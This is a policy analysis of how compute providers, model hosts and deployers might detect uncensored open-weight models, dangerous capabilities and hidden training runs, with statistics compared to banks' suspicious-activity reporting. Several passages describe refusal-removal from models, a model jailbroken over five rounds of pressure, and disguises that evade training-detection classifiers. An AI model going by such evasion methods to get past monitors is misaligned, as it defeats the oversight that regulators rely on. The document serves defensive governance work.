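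A list of banned models' fingerprints is hard to keep complete. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the original model's refusals. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it counted 3,471 of these modified models and 8,164 compressed copies of them, or about 2.4 copies each. Compression changes the fingerprint, so banning one model means listing three or four files. In late 2025 a new tool made it possible to remove refusals with a single command, and the number of new modified models rose from about 89 a month to 338. At the same ratio of copies, that would be about 1,150 new files a month.

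Developers could make copies of a model easier to trace by building identifying marks into its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no mention of provenance techniques in any of the developers' technical reports it examined.

A host could instead look for suspicious descriptions. When 10a Labs searched for keywords, a language model rejected 30% of the 17,727 results as false positives. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) improves on keyword matching by using a model's ancestry. Even a model with a bland description is probably uncensored if its maker created it by training an uncensored model on toxic data. In a test, the method found about 99% of the uncensored models, and about 99% of the models it flagged were uncensored. Keyword matching was right 74% of the time.

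However, half of the models in that test were uncensored, a much larger share than on a real host. Hugging Face had more than 700,000 language models at the time, and the method identified 11,598 uncensored ones among those it examined. If there were no others, the same error rates across the whole site would produce about 11,500 correct alarms and 8,000 false ones. The test cases were also fairly easy to classify, because many of the uncensored models carried an "uncensored" tag and the ordinary ones came from established organisations that described their safety work.

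A model that never refuses isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may contain no information that would help an attacker. Of 1,643 applications that used uncensored models, 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes.

### Testing what a model can do

Judging a model's abilities directly requires running it. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological dangers. Each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions and 200 open questions, and went through 298 five-round conversations in which an automated adversary pressed for dangerous help. That is 5,463 replies per model, so a host with 2 million models would need about 11 billion replies to test them all this way.

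Models with similar knowledge scored from 60.2 to 99.6 out of 100 on resisting pressure. One model refused the first request in a conversation but gave a detailed answer by the fifth round, so it would have passed a single-question test. Most of the multiple-choice questions covered basic science, and only 138 (3.7%) were specific enough to give direct practical help.

Another language model graded the conversations and open answers, and three human experts graded a sample. The automated judge ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but its scores were too high. It overstated resistance by 23.8 points, which makes a model look safer, and the harmfulness of answers by 18.4 points, which makes a model look more dangerous. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models. A law would need a pass mark, and if that were 80 for resistance, a model that experts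 scored at 60 could pass.

Tests in which a model uses software tools over many steps are more realistic but cost more. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for one run of a standard programming test, while *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one run of a test for general assistants can cost $2,829 with a leading model. These figures give a rough idea of what a multi-step test for dangerous abilities might cost, although none of them comes from such a test.

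| Cost of one test run | 2,000 models | 2 million models |
|---|---|---|
| $163 | $326,000 | $326 million |
| $2,829 | $5.7 million | $5.7 billion |

Most hosted models are small and would cost less to run, but someone would still have to set each one up. Testing every model is therefore still too expensive, although testing a few thousand of the most capable is affordable.

Cheaper tests may miss dangerous abilities. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, published results in March 2026 suggesting that tests understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks when they allow it only a modest amount of computing power. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that automated tests can cover many models but are poor at imitating the back-and-forth of real misuse. The alternatives, expert attackers and trials with human volunteers,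 are much harder to repeat for thousands of models.

When a model passes a safety test, a host also learns little about how safe it is on other subjects or after it has been modified. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found that five open-weight models complied with 14.7% of requests about trafficking and 85.7% of those about surveillance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that safety results varied even when researchers repeated the same fine-tuning with a different random starting point.

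None of these studies measures how often a capability test misses a dangerous model. To find out, researchers would need a set of models that experts already agree are dangerous, and harmless models that resemble them. Until such a set exists, it makes more sense for government specialists to test a small number of capable models and give hosts a list than for each host to judge for itself.

### Recognising a training run

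Compute providers have an easier task, because they need to know what kind of job is running rather than what the finished model can do. Training a model on a passage of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it without training, and a customer who wants to hide the training has to slow it down or spread it out.

Heim and colleagues describe earlier software that identified types of AI job with 95% accuracy, and warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake sends an innocent customer's name to a regulator. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a classifier with 98.2% accuracy. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, using nine built-in readings such as power, temperature and memory use, without looking at anyone's code or data. The classifier recognised 98.9% of training and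 wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

Here too, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when the events being detected are rare. If a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 50 are reportable training runs, those rates give 49 correct alarms and about 304 false ones. Heim and colleagues propose first excluding customers whose hardware could not support a large training run. The provider would then ask the remaining customers what they were doing, check their answers with the classifier and investigate unclear cases. If 200 jobs remain after the hardware filter, including all 50 training runs, the classifier raises about five false alarms.

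The provider also has to decide how many alarms justify a report. Rahman and Tajdari's main error rates are for 30-second recordings, and a 90-day job contains 259,200 of those. At a 3.06% error rate, nearly 8,000 recordings of a job that isn't training would still look like training. If one alarm were enough, the provider would report nearly every customer. Requiring most of a day's recordings to look like training would prevent reports caused by random errors, but the provider would still report a harmless job that looks like training all day.

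Customers can also disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of disguise, and their classifier usually recognised training under a disguise it had never seen. It caught only 43% of the training hidden by the hardest disguise, which was built with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It did much better when the training ran on several chips at once, because the traffic between them gives further clues. But the largest machines in the study had eight chips, and nobody has shown that the same accuracy holds for a run on 900 or 32,000 chips.

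The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud company checking a tenant can usually trust readings from its own machines, but a government checking the cloud company can't. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that current chips provide few readings an outsider can trust.

An inspector could use separate equipment to identify what a chip is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for previously unseen models. The method needs physical access to the machines, and they have tried it on only one chip.

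The task may also get harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and running a model may come to look more alike.

### What banks' reports have achieved

Banks have had to report suspicious customers for decades, so they offer the longest record of a comparable duty. American banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Firms also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, which they must file whether or not they suspect anything.

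The review doesn't give the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. The tax service's criminal investigators searched FinCEN's data in 94% of their cases, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with a filing. The reports therefore seem more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. That is discouraging for a fallback regime, whose main purpose is to find developers nobody has listed.

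In the same year, filings were connected to 5,957 FBI arrests and 2,795 convictions. That is about one arrest for every 800 suspicious activity reports, though the comparison is rough because some of the filings were cash reports, other agencies make arrests too, and a case can draw on many reports. It is unclear how many of those people the FBI would have caught without the filings. Filings were linked to 47.6% of active FBI investigations in its organised-crime drug programme but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism, which is closer to the catastrophic misuse that worries AI regulators.

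FinCEN gives neither the total cost of compliance nor an estimate of how much crime the reports prevent. As an illustration, if each report takes four hours at $50 an hour, writing the reports costs $960 million a year. Monitoring the accounts that never lead to a report would add to that. Banks also have a reason to report too much, because FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties during the year, while an unnecessary report costs a bank little more than the staff time to write it.

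Two other FinCEN programmes rely less on a bank's judgement. In one, investigators name a suspect and banks search their records. In 2025 investigators named 6,883 suspects, and banks found 64,259 matches. In the other, fraud victims and their banks report a theft, and FinCEN asks foreign partners to freeze the money. Of the $362.6 million reported in 2025, partners froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million to victims. Both programmes are closer to checking a list of banned models, or acting on a complaint from someone shown in a deepfake, than to having to spot danger unprompted.

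The comparison with banking holds best for large compute providers. They have named customers, billing records and staff who could write reports, and a few providers would probably file many of them. In banking, the ten most frequent filers submitted about 45% of suspicious activity reports in 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

The comparison with banks' checks for money laundering fails in two ways. Banks can learn from thousands of convictions what laundering looks like, whereas AI firms have no comparable record of people who trained or used a model for a catastrophic attack. Launderers also tend to move money repeatedly, so a bank that misses one transfer may notice the next, but a model host may have only one chance to spot a dangerous user, when that person downloads the file.

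### Which harms each firm can recognise

The table assumes that a firm tries to detect the harm and has the customer's ordinary records.

| Firm | Recognises well | Recognises poorly | Can hardly recognise at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Large, undisguised training runs; customers on an official list | Disguised training; the purpose of a medium-sized job | What a finished model can do; one person's misuse of a model on a rented server |
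| Model host | Exact copies of banned files; files that attack the user's computer; undressing tools that fail a simple picture test | Altered copies; uncensored models with vague descriptions | A new model's ability to help with a weapon; copies made by distillation |
| Deployer | Damaging actions by its own product; unfair results, if it measures them | Misuse spread across many accounts; dangerous requests with an innocent explanation | Hidden flaws in a model it didn't build |
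| Distribution channel | Apps that openly undress people; sellers that a court or regulator has named | Harmful features hidden inside an ordinary app | Private use of a downloaded model |

The harms in the last column include most of the catastrophic ones. For those, an intermediary needs someone else to make the judgement first.

A trial could settle much of the disagreement about the other two columns. A few compute providers and model hosts would report under draft rules for a year, then publish how many reports they made, what share proved correct, how much each cost and how long innocent customers were delayed. The regulator would publish how many reports led to an investigation it would not otherwise have opened.

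Dangerous models that go unflagged are harder to count. To be fairly confident that fewer than one in 10,000 unflagged models is dangerous, testers would have to examine about 30,000 at random and find no dangerous ones. At a rate of one in 10,000, a host with 2 million models would still have 200 dangerous ones.

Testing firms with planted cases would be cheaper. Officials could rent chips under cover and disguise a harmless training run, or upload altered copies of a harmless model that they had placed on the banned list. If the firms caught 80 of 100 planted cases, their true detection rate for cases of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%. Officials would need to keep inventing disguises, because firms would soon learn to recognise the old ones.
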